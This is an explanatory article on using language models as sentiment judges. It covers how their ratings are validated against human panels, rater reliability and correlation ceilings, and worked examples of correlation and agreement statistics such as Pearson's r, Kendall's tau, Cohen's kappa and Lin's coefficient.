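# Language models as judges of sentiment: agreement with human raters and the limits of correlation

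## What a sentiment judge is and what it is used for

Sentiment, also known as valence, is how positive or negative a text is. Sentiment analysis is the use of computers to rate it, either as a category or as a point on a scale. Companies apply it to product reviews, traders to news, and political scientists to speeches and social media posts. For about twenty years, most sentiment analysis used word lists and purpose-built statistical classifiers. Since about 2023, many researchers have instead given the text to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and asked it for a rating. A language model used this way is called a sentiment judge.

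The judge's ratings usually stand in for the ratings that people would have given. To find out how well they do this, researchers ask a group of people, the panel, to rate some of the same texts. Each text is called an item, and researchers compare the judge's rating of an item with its reference score, which is normally the panel's mean rating.

### What the rating refers to

The survey *Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2020) lists these forms of rating: a label (positive, negative or neutral), a star rating, and a score between 0 and 1. A label discards degree, so "the soup was fine" and "this was the best week of my life" are both positive. A scale keeps the degree but requires a finer judgment, and two people who agree that a text is positive may still disagree over whether it deserves a 5 or a 6.

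The sentiment of a text also depends on the target being judged. "The hotel was a dump but the receptionist was wonderful" is mixed as a whole, negative towards the hotel and positive towards the receptionist. A headline about a factory fire is negative in tone but may be good news for a competitor whose shares a trader holds. If the prompt doesn't name a target, a researcher who sees only the score cannot tell which interpretation it reflects.

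The gap between what a writer felt and what a reader perceives is an even harder problem. Mohammad gives the example of a speaker, Sarah, who says that the war in Syria has created a refugee crisis. The event is terrible, but Sarah may be a newsreader doing her job. *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (2021) separates the emotion a speaker feels from the emotion a reader attributes to the speaker, the emotion the speaker is trying to convey, and the emotion the words evoke in the reader. Papers often claim to infer what the speaker feels, and this is perhaps the claim they most often misuse.

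*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how far the emotions readers perceive can differ from those writers express. The study collected 729 social media posts from 123 American users, who marked the emotions in their own posts from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six other people and five language models then tried to identify what each writer had expressed. Agreement with the writers, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. The models did better than the people on most emotions, but their agreement with the writers was still low. Telling grief from disappointment is harder than telling positive from negative, so the gap for sentiment is probably smaller. Even so, a panel of strangers can only supply perceived sentiment, and a judge that matched the panel perfectly would be a good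 measure of how texts come across to readers. One practical reason to accept that measure is that raters agree with one another more when asked about the reader's emotion, according to earlier work reviewed in *GoodNewsEveryone* (2019).

### One sentence through the procedure

An invented sentence can serve as an example: "The train was forty minutes late, but the guard found me a seat and a cup of tea." The procedure in Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, is convenient to follow because they published their prompts, scales and instructions to human raters.

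In their shortest prompt, Vaugrante and Hagendorff tell the model to "rate whether the given sentence is positive or negative" from 1 to 7, where 1 is very negative, 4 neutral and 7 very positive, and to return the score in a fixed format that a program can read. Longer versions add guidance and example sentences with their scores. Other versions use scales of −3 to 3, 0 to 1, or 0 to 100. A judge design is a combination of model, prompt and scale. Ten models, three prompts and four scales gave them 120 designs to compare.

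Suppose the judge uses the 0–100 scale and returns 75 for the train sentence. The human raters used 1 to 7, so the researcher has to convert:

rescaled score = 1 + 6 × (score − lowest possible) ÷ (highest possible − lowest possible)

This gives 1 + 6 × 0.75 = 5.5. A judge's score of 1 on the −3 to 3 scale would become 5. The conversion assumes that a model spreads its answers over 0–100 in the same way that people spread theirs over seven labelled points.

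Ten people also rate the sentence, using a scale with a short description beside each number (5 is "mildly positive tone"). Say they answer 5, 5, 6, 4, 5, 5, 6, 5, 4 and 6. Their mean, 5.1, becomes the reference score, so the judge's score is 0.4 points too high. Some of that gap may be due to which raters were chosen, since another ten might easily have averaged 4.9 or 5.3. A judge restricted to whole numbers could not have returned 5.1.

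A single item can't show how well the judge agrees with the panel. Vaugrante and Hagendorff repeated the comparison over 501 sentences, which gives two columns of numbers, the judge's and the panel's. A researcher then summarizes the columns with a correlation, an average gap or some other statistic, which is what readers of the paper see.

### What language models replaced

The oldest automatic method is the sentiment dictionary, which *Towards a science of human stories* (2017) defines as a set of words with ratings. A program looks up a text's words and combines their ratings. VADER, which Hutto and Gilbert introduced in 2014, adds rules to the word list and returns a score between −1 and 1. TextBlob is a similar tool. Both are fast and free, and users can trace a score back to the words that produced it.

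Their weakness is that sentiment often does not come from single words. Mohammad's example, "Another Monday, and another week working my tail off", is plainly a grumble but contains no overtly negative word. Words also change with context. "Hugs" conveys affection when a mother hugs her daughter, but not when a pipeline hugs a state border.

Trained classifiers partly fixed this. A classifier learns from texts that people have labelled instead of consulting a fixed list, and influential work of 2002 applied the idea to customer reviews. According to *Mining social media data for biomedical signals and health-related behavior* (2020), such classifiers can use grammatical position and features of the whole sentence or document as well as word scores, but researchers have to train most of them for each task. This training requires examples labelled by people. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann,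 Röttger and colleagues, 2025) describes how this work changed in social science. Student assistants or subject experts once coded the texts. When there was too much text for them to code, researchers used human labels to train classifiers, and more recently many have turned to language models.

Language models are appealing because they simplify classification. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (Bedemariam, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) describes the process as collecting the data, feeding it in and reading off the result. *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (2026) cites studies in which GPT-4 labelled texts at least as accurately as crowd workers, and another in which GPT models performed well at psychological text analysis in 12 languages. A word list would have to be rebuilt for each language.

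Language models judge sentiment much more accurately than the older tools. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that the language-model judges differed from the panel's mean by an average of 0.37 points per sentence, compared with 1.18 for VADER and 1.46 for TextBlob. Part of the older tools' error may come from converting their −1 to 1 scores to a seven-point scale they weren't designed for. A language model, Grok 4.1, also wrote the test sentences, which may be tidier than what people post online. Still, a threefold difference is probably too large for either factor to explain fully.

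Word lists are still used, mostly because they cost very little to run. *Hybrid News Sentiment Engine* (2026), a system for scoring financial headlines, combines a word list, a statistical model and a language model, but keeps the language model off by default to save money.

### Three uses

Social scientists use a sentiment judge to turn a large body of text into a variable. A researcher might want to know whether posts that mention one topic are more negative than posts that mention another, or whether the tone of party manifestos has changed. Individual scores matter little here, so the researcher runs a regression on thousands of them to estimate the difference between groups or the trend. Businesses also have large collections of text to analyze. Bedemariam and colleagues, at Amazon, worked with over 13,000 comments in which employees named one thing they wanted senior leaders to know.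 A language model condensed these into themes, each with a name that had to convey sentiment as well as topic, and other models then judged whether the parts of each summary fitted together. Those judges rated fit, not sentiment, but the example shows the volume of text that makes human reading expensive.

*Large Language Model-Driven Small-Capitalization Trading* (2026) dates the first usable sentiment signals in finance to nearly two decades before language models, when researchers found that pessimistic wording in the media helped to predict returns. In the first versions of *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023), an early example of using a language model, Lopez-Lira and Tang asked ChatGPT whether a headline was good, bad or irrelevant news for a firm's share price and converted the answer into a number. They later found that scores from GPT-4 also predicted how prices drifted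 after the initial reaction, especially for small companies and negative news. *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (2026) describes converting such labels or scores into trading signals as a common use of the models, in some cases with a positive headline leading directly to a purchase.

Traders can check sentiment scores against prices, so they may not care whether a human reader would agree with the scores. A model that reads sentiment more accurately may not predict prices any better. *LLM-Based vs. Lexicon-Based Sentiment Signals for Tail-Risk Detection in Meme Stocks* (2026) compared VADER with language-model scores for shares that rise and fall with online enthusiasm. Simple language-model scores of bullishness explained almost none of the variation in the next day's returns. A composite index explained about 8% of the variation for the cinema chain AMC,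 but was not statistically significant for GameStop or Nokia.

The third use is in experiments on AI models, where the judge rates a model's own output. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what its writer probably thought of the person, allowing five answers from "very negative" to "very positive". They converted the answers to equally spaced scores from 0 to 1 and compared averages across models, languages and regions. These scores measure sentiment towards a named target as perceived by the model that wrote the text.

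### Two meanings of "validated"

A paper that reports its judge is validated may be claiming either that the judge ranks texts from most negative to most positive as people do, or that conclusions drawn from the judge's scores match those that human scores would have produced. A high correlation with human raters supports the first claim, but papers often present it as if it supported both.

A judge whose scores correlate well with human ratings can still lead to wrong conclusions. The correlation describes the whole set of items, from the most negative to the most positive, while a conclusion usually depends on a difference between two groups within that set, which may be small. Even with leading models, Baumann and colleagues reached wrong conclusions on about 31% of the hypotheses they tested, and accurate labelling reduced the risk without removing it. A judge can also be inaccurate on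 individual items and still give an accurate average. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's test, VADER was far off on individual sentences, but its errors nearly cancelled out, and its average over all the sentences was within 0.05 points of the human average. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) sensibly treats language models as powerful but imperfect measuring instruments.

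Of 433 text-generation papers that used both a model judge and human evaluation, 254 (58.7%) explicitly compared the two. These counts come from *Order in the Evaluation Court* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026), since retitled *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*. Yang and colleagues used language models to extract information from 14,171 papers at four conferences between 2020 and 2025, then narrowed these to 3,334 papers on the 30 most common text-generation tasks. The 58.7% excludes papers that used a judge without human raters, and so had no human ratings to check it against. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite the same study as finding that fewer than 8% of language-generation studies with a model judge explicitly validate it against humans. This gets the denominator wrong, because the 254 papers are under 8% of all 3,334, many of which used no judge, including nearly all those on machine translation.

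So the neglect is less extreme than the citation implies, though 179 papers included both kinds of evaluation and did not explicitly compare them. Most of these judges were also rating qualities such as relevance or correctness, so the rate is only a rough guide to sentiment. The review by Baumann and colleagues is more relevant. It covers 93 papers from 2022 to 2025 that test or give guidance on language models as annotators for social science, including sentiment analysis. Of these, 85 recommend the models, at least under some conditions, and 48 of the 85 disregard validation. Only four papers mention that errors in the labels could lead to false conclusions in later analysis.

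## Human ratings as the standard of comparison

The reference score for the train sentence depended partly on which ten people rated it. The correlation between a model's scores and the panel's therefore depends partly on who was on the panel, and researchers can use the individual ratings to estimate how much.

### Why reference scores are noisy

Vaugrante and Hagendorff recruited raters through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and averaged ten ratings per sentence. Agreement on sentiment was 0.86 on Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as much as chance would produce. This is high for a matter of judgment, probably in part because the researchers had asked for sentences at varying levels of sentiment. People agree more easily about texts that range from very negative to very positive than about texts that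 are all mildly pleasant. Agreement on toxicity, meaning how offensive or hateful a sentence is, was 0.68.

Real posts are harder to rate. Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016), in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, analysed more than 1.6 million tweets in 13 European languages, which people had labelled negative, neutral or positive according to the poster's attitude. About 15% of the tweets were labelled twice, either by the same person or by two different people. On English tweets, raters repeated their own earlier label 78% of the time (alpha 0.74) and matched another rater's label 68% of the time (alpha 0.61). Only about 3% of the pairs from different people combined a positive label with a negative one, so nearly all the disagreement was over whether a tweet was neutral.

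Raters who contradict themselves have made a slip or met a borderline case, but raters who are each consistent and still disagree with one another have different standards. Such disagreement was common in tweets about the companies in the Dow Jones share index, where alpha was 0.82 for raters' agreement with themselves and 0.44 for agreement between raters. Each rater apparently had a settled but different idea of what counted as good news for a share.

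Mozetič and colleagues proposed that agreement between raters approximates the best score a classifier can reach. Their English classifier, of a type that predates language models, reached 0.52, while agreement between people was 0.61. Their proposal was a sensible rough guide, but the true limit is higher than the agreement between two people, especially when the classifier or judge is compared with the average of several people's ratings.

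### Reliability and the correlation ceiling

An item's true sentiment here means the average rating that an unlimited number of similar people would give it. Each actual rating is the true sentiment plus noise, which may come from the rater's mistakes, mood or personal standards. The reliability of a single rating, written R_1, is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from true differences between items. Two independent raters share only the true sentiment, so the correlation between their ratings is also R_1.

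When a researcher averages k raters, the true part stays as it was and the variance of the noise falls to one kth. The reliability of the mean, R_k, follows from a formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910:

R_k = k × R_1 ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × R_1)

The alpha for Vaugrante and Hagendorff's sentences, 0.86, can serve as R_1. Unlike a correlation, alpha is lower when some raters give higher numbers than others across the board, but the two are close enough for this purpose. If single ratings have a variance of 1, then 0.86 of that is true variance and 0.14 is noise. Averaging ten people's ratings cuts the noise to 0.014, so R_10 is 0.86 ÷ 0.874, or 0.984. The mean ratings from a second panel of ten similar people would correlate about 0.98 with those from the first.

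Even a perfect judge, which returned the true sentiment of every item, wouldn't correlate 1 with the panel's mean, because the mean contains some noise. Its highest expected correlation is the correlation ceiling, √R_k, which here is √0.984, or 0.99. The ceiling is √R_k rather than R_k because only the panel's mean is noisy, whereas in a comparison between two panels both means are.

*Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) derives the ceiling from the definition of correlation. The covariance between a perfect judge's scores and the panel's means equals the variance of the perfect scores, because the noise in the means is uncorrelated with those scores. Dividing by the product of the two standard deviations gives the square root of the ratio of the perfect scores' variance to the variance of the panel's means. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) reaches the same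 result and adds that a model near the bound probably has little room for real improvement, even if its correlation is well below 1.

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that every item has the same number of ratings and the same amount of noise. Sentiment data rarely meet these conditions, because raters will disagree less about "I love it" than about "well, that happened". Cumlin's method estimates the noise separately for each item, and he suggests using at least 50 items with three or more ratings each. Cumlin tested the method by splitting the raters of four existing datasets into halves. The square of the ceiling should equal the correlation between two similar panels. It was within 0.01 of the correlation between the halves for three datasets, but for the fourth it was 0.26 and the halves correlated at 0.30.

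A large panel doesn't guarantee a high ceiling. One of Cumlin's datasets recorded how emotionally intense people found 60 songs, with an average of 57 ratings per song, and the ratings from the two halves of the panel correlated at only 0.50. Ceilings also vary within a dataset. A model that predicts how good recorded speech sounds correlated at 0.87 with human ratings overall, close to the ceiling of 0.95. On clips with bursts of distortion, its correlation fell to 0.39 and the ceiling fell to 0.70. The 0.39 alone therefore overstates the model's error, because some of the shortfall came from the listeners. A researcher who tests a sentiment judge on a difficult subset, such as sarcastic posts, needs the ceiling for that subset.

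### Agreeing with people better than people agree

Suppose a researcher compares one of the ten raters with the mean of the other nine. The expected correlation is √(R_1 × R_9), or √(0.86 × 0.982), which is 0.92. The same rater would have an expected correlation of only 0.86 with any one of the others. The rater's scores are the same in both comparisons, but averaging the other nine raters' scores removes most of their noise, which raises the correlation.

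The table shows the results of this calculation for panels of different sizes, with raters who correlate either 0.86 or 0.61 with one another. The lower figure is roughly the level of agreement on the English tweets.

| Raters in the panel | One further rater, if R_1 = 0.86 | Perfect judge, if R_1 = 0.86 | One further rater, if R_1 = 0.61 | Perfect judge, if R_1 = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
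| 3 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.97 |

Suppose a judge correlates 0.90 with the mean of ten people who correlate 0.86 with each other. A paper could report both numbers and conclude that the judge agrees with humans better than humans agree with each other. But another typical rater would correlate 0.92 with the same mean, so the judge is slightly worse than one person. It appears better only because it was compared with an average, while the raters were compared with each other individually.

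In *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark that covers grammar and translation in many languages, the mean rating of three model judges correlated 0.78 with the mean rating of three humans. The paper describes this as at least as high as agreement among the humans, whose pairwise correlation was about 0.71. By the Spearman–Brown formula, though, the mean ratings of two panels of three such people would correlate about 0.88. A single judge and a single human correlated about 0.65, which is also lower than the 0.71 between two humans. The judges therefore agreed with people less than people agreed with each other, though their ratings may well be good enough for the benchmark.

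Sometimes the judge still outperforms a single human rater in a fair comparison. *REGARD* (2026), a study of emotional tone in text from 19 language models, collected three human ratings for each of 300 items. Alpha for valence was only 0.53, but the average of two model judges correlated 0.85 with the human mean. With an R_1 of 0.53, one rater should correlate about 0.60 with the mean of the other two, and the ceiling for a panel of three is about 0.88. The judges' average therefore did far better than a single rater would and came close to the ceiling. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's sentiment judges averaged an alpha of about 0.96 against the panel's mean, also above the 0.92 expected of one person. A fair test compares the judge and a human with the same average of other people's ratings, and formal tests of whether a judge can replace a rater are based on this idea.

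### Reliable panels can measure different things

High reliability means that similar people would give about the same ratings again. Reliable ratings can still be invalid, because the raters may be answering a different question from the one the researcher had in mind.

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used a dataset of 1,600 summaries, produced by 16 systems that had each summarized 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. A language model then rated the same summaries. Its scores had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' mean, depending on the quality being rated, and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers' mean.

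Noise in the crowdworkers' ratings can't explain why the judge agreed with them less than with the experts. For coherence, the reliability of the mean rating was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers. A judge could in principle have correlated 0.91 with the crowdworkers, but this one correlated only 0.03. A weak judge can't explain the gap either, because the experts' mean predicted the crowdworkers' ratings just as badly. When Narayanan compared models of increasing size, up to 64 times the smallest, average correlation rose from 0.13 to 0.55 with the experts but never exceeded 0.06 with the crowdworkers.

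The crowdworkers' scores varied by news article but did not differ by more than chance between the systems that wrote the summaries. The system accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores. The crowdworkers may have been partly rating the news story, though Narayanan does not identify the cause. Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts rated in two rounds and saw one another's first scores before the second, which may have increased their agreement. So the result shows that the panels were not interchangeable, but it doesn't prove that the experts were right.

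Narayanan tested only one dataset, and the task was summary quality, not sentiment. Most adults have far more practice at reading tone than at grading summaries, so two sentiment panels would probably not diverge this much. Still, for sentiment too, high reliability does not show that a panel answered the intended question. Raters asked about sentiment might all rate how pleasant the topic is instead, and give a calm, factual account of a funeral a 2. Their mean rating would be highly reliable, but a judge that correctly rated the tone as neutral would look inaccurate. Researchers sometimes divide a correlation by its ceiling to correct for noise in the ratings, but with a ceiling near 1 this would barely change the correlation.

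Narayanan suggests checking how much of the variation in a panel's ratings lies between the groups that a study will compare. If none does, the panel may be insensitive to what the researcher wants to measure. The check is less conclusive for sentiment than for ranking summarization systems, because two groups of texts may really have the same average tone. Having a second, differently recruited panel rate some of the items is still worthwhile. At a minimum, a paper that reports agreement "with humans" should state who they were and what they were asked.

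### Writers and readers

Some studies compare the model's ratings with the writer's own instead of a panel's. Online reviews make this easy because each one comes with a star rating from its writer. Winter, Zacharias and Hartwig (2026), in *Using LLMs as sentiment analyzers to predict review helpfulness*, gave GPT-4 the text of 28,900 product reviews and asked it to infer the star ratings. Its answers correlated at 0.76 with the writers' ratings. It missed the exact rating for 37% of the reviews, but was off by two or more stars for only about 5%.

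A correlation of 0.76 with star ratings is hard to compare with the higher figures for panel means, because a star rating is one person's answer, with no averaging to reduce the noise. It can also reflect things left out of the review, such as a late delivery. Since each review has only one author, nobody can calculate the reliability of its rating by comparing several people's ratings.

Winter and colleagues also selected 400 of the reviews, with equal numbers at each star level, and had 1,063 people each read one and guess its rating. For each additional star by which GPT-4 had missed the writer's rating, the readers' error rose by about 0.4 of a star, after controlling for the review's length and actual rating. So at least part of the model's error came from reviews whose words were a poor guide to their stars. On those reviews, the model could agree with a panel of readers while disagreeing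 with the writer.

In Li and colleagues' study of social media posts, by contrast, the models recovered about half of the emotions that writers had marked, while human readers recovered between 24% and 29%. The share of answers that were correct was about the same for models and readers, so the models did not recover more emotions by guessing more freely. If a researcher had used the readers' answers as the standard, some of the cases in which the models identified the writer's emotions more accurately would have counted as errors.

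Readers similar to the writer also scored slightly higher. Half of the readers for each post shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and the other half differed in at least two of these. On the F1 score, which combines the share of emotions found with the share of answers that were correct, the similar readers scored 0.32 and the dissimilar ones 0.28. The difference was statistically significant, and adding more dissimilar readers would not have removed it.

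### Disagreement as information

The reliability formulas treat every difference between raters as noise. Plank (2022) argues in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that much of this variation is genuine, because people can view a text differently and more than one answer may be plausible.

A mean rating can hide disagreement among raters. Five people might read the post "Great, another meeting." as sarcasm and rate it 2, while five others take it at face value and rate it 6. The mean is 4, the same as for a bus timetable that all ten rate 4. A judge that gave both a 4 would match the reference scores perfectly, even though no rater gave the post a 4. Adding raters would make the mean more stable, but it wouldn't make it a better description of what any of them thinks.

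*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divides disagreement among raters into differences in which label they believe is right and inconsistency in how they express that belief. Researchers can reasonably assume a single true score when inconsistency is the main problem. When beliefs differ, researchers have to represent the different readings, for instance by reporting the spread of ratings along with the mean.

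Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, describe another problem, which arises when raters can give only one answer. Someone who finds both 5 and 6 reasonable has to pick one, and people may make that choice differently from models. The paper proposes letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable.

Guerdan and colleagues tested the consequences with toxicity ratings of online comments and five language models. The usual way to choose a judge is to take the model that most often matches the majority label. In one comparison, the model chosen this way agreed with people on whether a comment was toxic in 55% of cases, while another model agreed in 84%, making the chosen judge 34% worse in relative terms. However, the human raters had given only one answer per comment, so the researchers had to assume how often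 a person who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". The 34% figure assumes a rate of 30%. At rates of 20% or less, the usual method chose the best judge.

The experiment shows that the form of the question can change which judge looks best, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The problem must also arise on a seven-point sentiment scale, because two neighbouring points are often both reasonable. It probably does less damage there, since choosing 5 instead of 6 is a smaller mistake than choosing "not toxic" instead of "toxic".

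### Human ratings influenced by a model

Rating texts from scratch is slow, so a researcher may instead show people the model's answers and ask them to correct mistakes. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how this affects the human ratings used as the standard. Their experiment was preregistered, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting the data. They report 7,000 annotations from 350 annotators.

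In the main part of the experiment, people labelled 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic, using a list of 20 themes. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them selected it. Some worked unaided, while others saw GPT-4's suggestions as text, as text identified as coming from an AI, or as answers already highlighted.

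In a study by Schroeder and colleagues, unaided panels agreed with 40% of GPT-4's suggestions. Panels that had seen the suggestions agreed with 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the researchers presented them, but seeing the suggestions did not make people faster. When the researchers used labels from people who had seen text suggestions as the standard, GPT-4's F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its own labels had not changed.

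The suggestions may have helped some people notice themes they would otherwise have missed. But even if every change was an improvement, the new labels could no longer serve as an independent test of the model. The changes could also alter a study's findings. Unaided panels identified "basing decisions on data" as a motive for vaccination in 4 excerpts, making it the rarest of three personal motives. Panels with text suggestions identified it in 19, level with the second most common motive.

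Suggestions may sway people less about tone than about a list of 20 themes, because people can judge more quickly and confidently whether a text is positive. But a rater hesitating between 4 and 6 can easily accept a suggested 5.

Shared suggestions also distort the reliability calculation, which requires raters' errors to be independent. In the New York experiment, the share of labels on which all five people agreed rose from 8% to 38% when the suggestions were already highlighted. If five people accept the same mistaken suggestion, the Spearman–Brown formula counts their mistake as true sentiment. The judge's correlation and its ceiling both rise, and researchers cannot detect the problem from either number. They therefore need to collect human ratings before the raters see any of the judge's output, and guard against crowdworkers consulting a chatbot on their own.

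## What correlation and agreement statistics measure

Even with independent ratings from a good panel, a researcher has to choose a statistic to compare the judge's scores with those ratings. Most papers report a correlation. Other statistics penalize different errors, so the same judge can look perfect on one and mediocre on another.

The table illustrates the differences with five invented texts. It gives the panel's mean rating of each text on a seven-point scale, followed by the scores of three invented judges.

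| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | Text 5 | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | |
| Judge A | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | One point too high |
| Judge B | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | Compressed towards the middle |
| Judge C | 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | Right on average, wrong in order |

### Correlation and rank order

Pearson's r measures how closely the judge's scores follow a straight line when a researcher plots them against the panel's:

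r = covariance ÷ (panel's standard deviation × judge's standard deviation)

The covariance is found by multiplying the panel's distance from its mean by the judge's distance from its mean for each text, then averaging the products. The panel's distances are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and Judge C's are −2, 0, −1, 2 and 1. The products are 4, 0, 0, 2 and 2, which average 1.6. The variance, or average squared distance from the mean, is 2 for both sets of scores. Both standard deviations are therefore √2, their product is 2, and r is 1.6 ÷ 2, or 0.8.

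Pearson's r is unaffected by a constant offset or by compression. Judge A's scores are all one point higher than the panel's, and so is their mean, so their distances from the mean are the same as the panel's and r is 2 ÷ 2, or 1. Judge B's distances from the mean are half the panel's, which halves both the covariance and the judge's standard deviation, so r is again 1.

Correlation is also undefined for a judge that gives every text the same score, because the formula then divides by zero. This happened in *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in which a language model graded exam answers in German law. On part of the marking scheme, the model gave the same score to all 15 answers written by other models.

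Spearman's rho is Pearson's r calculated on ranks. If d is the difference between a text's two ranks and there are no ties, then for n texts:

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Judge C's ranks are 1, 3, 2, 5 and 4. Four of them are off by one place, so rho is 1 − 24 ÷ 120, or 0.8. Judges A and B keep the panel's order and have a rho of 1. Because rho depends only on order, a judge that returned 4, 4.1, 4.2, 4.3 and 7 would also have a rho of 1, although its r would be only 0.77.

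Kendall's tau compares texts two at a time:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Five texts make ten pairs. Judge C orders eight pairs as the panel does and reverses two, so its tau is 0.6. Judges A and B again have a tau of 1. *Correlation analysis in clinical and experimental studies* likewise explains a tau of 0.60 as 80% of pairs agreeing and 20% disagreeing.

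That reading fails when there are ties, and short scales produce many of them. Suppose Judge B had to return whole numbers and gave 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5. Seven pairs would be in the right order, none would be reversed, and three would be tied. Dividing by all ten pairs gives 0.70, a version known as tau-a. The more common tau-b partly adjusts for ties:

tau-b = (same order − opposite order) ÷ √((all pairs − pairs tied by the panel) × (all pairs − pairs tied by the judge))

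Here that is 7 ÷ √(10 × 7), or 0.84. A third statistic, gamma, leaves out tied pairs and gives 1. A paper that reports "Kendall's tau" should therefore say which version it used.

Ties also make it unfair to compare judge designs that use different scales. If a judge spread 501 sentences evenly over seven whole numbers, about one pair in seven would be tied. Even if the judge never ranked a pair in the opposite order from the panel, its tau-b could not exceed 0.93 if the panel's means had no ties. A judge on a 0–100 scale would have far fewer ties and a higher maximum tau-b.

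### Agreement on labels

When the output is a label such as "positive" or "negative", the simplest statistic is the share of texts on which judge and panel match. Some matches would happen by chance, and Cohen's kappa adjusts for them:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the judge and the human panel would agree if each kept its label frequencies but assigned the labels at random. Suppose the panel calls 95 of 100 posts positive. The judge correctly labels two of the five negative posts and wrongly labels three positive ones as negative. The two agree on 94 posts. Chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.905, so kappa is only 0.37. With equal numbers of positive and negative posts, the same 94% agreement would give a kappa of 0.88.

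*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because of this sensitivity to uneven labels, and reports raw agreement with two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. For the 100 posts, these would be 0.88 and 0.93. With two labels, PABAK is twice the raw agreement, minus one, so it adds no information. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports both raw agreement and kappa. Reporting both is more useful, and the low kappa in the example reflects a real problem, since the judge missed three of the five negative posts, a serious fault if the study is about complaints.

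Kappa can detect disagreement at a cut-off that a correlation misses. If a score below 4 counts as negative, the panel scores two of the five texts as negative and Judge A only one. A study that used Judge A would report half the true share of negative texts, despite an r of 1. Judge C gets the share right, but only one of the two texts it labels negative is negative by the panel's scores. Kappa for negative against the rest is 0.55 for Judge A, 1 for Judge B and 0.17 for Judge C. Nagl and colleagues used kappa to measure agreement at a cut-off because a German law exam has a pass mark. Their judge's scores had an r of 0.76 with the mean human grade and a kappa of 0.60 on pass or fail.

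A kappa calculated only on positive and negative labels leaves out neutral texts, which account for much of the disagreement over sentiment. *VISTA* (2026), an audit of models that process both images and text, used GPT-5.2 to rate sentiment towards a named target from 1 to 5. Two people also scored 100 of the responses. *VISTA* reports 91.5% agreement and a kappa of 0.87 for positive versus negative. These figures can't both come from the same two-label comparison, because 91.5% agreement on two labels allows a kappa of at most 0.83. The kappa may include neutral as a third label. Disagreements were concentrated at a score of 3, and *VISTA* treats them as harmless because its results use only the share of negative responses. But that share falls if the judge gives a 3 where people would give a 2.

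### Agreement on a scale

Plain kappa works badly for scores because it treats a one-point difference the same as a large one. Judges A, B and C are never more than one point from the panel, but treating each score as a separate label gives them kappas of −0.19, 0.09 and 0, which would suggest that all three are useless. One remedy is to report the share of scores that fall within a point of each other, as *M-GATE* does alongside exact agreement. All three judges would have 100% agreement by that measure.

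Weighted kappa uses a penalty that grows with the size of the miss:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty observed ÷ average penalty expected by chance)

The most common penalty is the squared gap between the scores. Judge A's average squared gap is 1. Pairing its scores with the panel's at random would give an average of 5, so its weighted kappa is 1 − 1 ÷ 5, or 0.8. Weighted kappa is also 0.8 for Judge B (1 − 0.5 ÷ 2.5) and Judge C (1 − 0.8 ÷ 4). If the penalty is the gap itself instead of its square, weighted kappa falls to 0.44 for Judge A, 0.55 for Judge B and 0.50 for Judge C.

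Lin's concordance coefficient, introduced in 1989, measures how close the points lie to the line on which judge and panel give equal scores. Vallejos (2026), in *Agreement coefficients for continuous variables*, gives the formula:

Lin's coefficient = 2 × covariance ÷ (panel's variance + judge's variance + (difference between the means)²)

The calculations for the three judges are:

- Judge A: 2 × 2 ÷ (2 + 2 + 1²) = 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8
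- Judge B: 2 × 1 ÷ (2 + 0.5 + 0²) = 2 ÷ 2.5 = 0.8
- Judge C: 2 × 1.6 ÷ (2 + 2 + 0²) = 3.2 ÷ 4 = 0.8

These figures use population variances, which divide by the number of texts, so the result always equals weighted kappa with squared penalties. Many programs divide by one less than the number of texts, which would raise Judge A's figure to 0.83. The difference is negligible with hundreds of texts.

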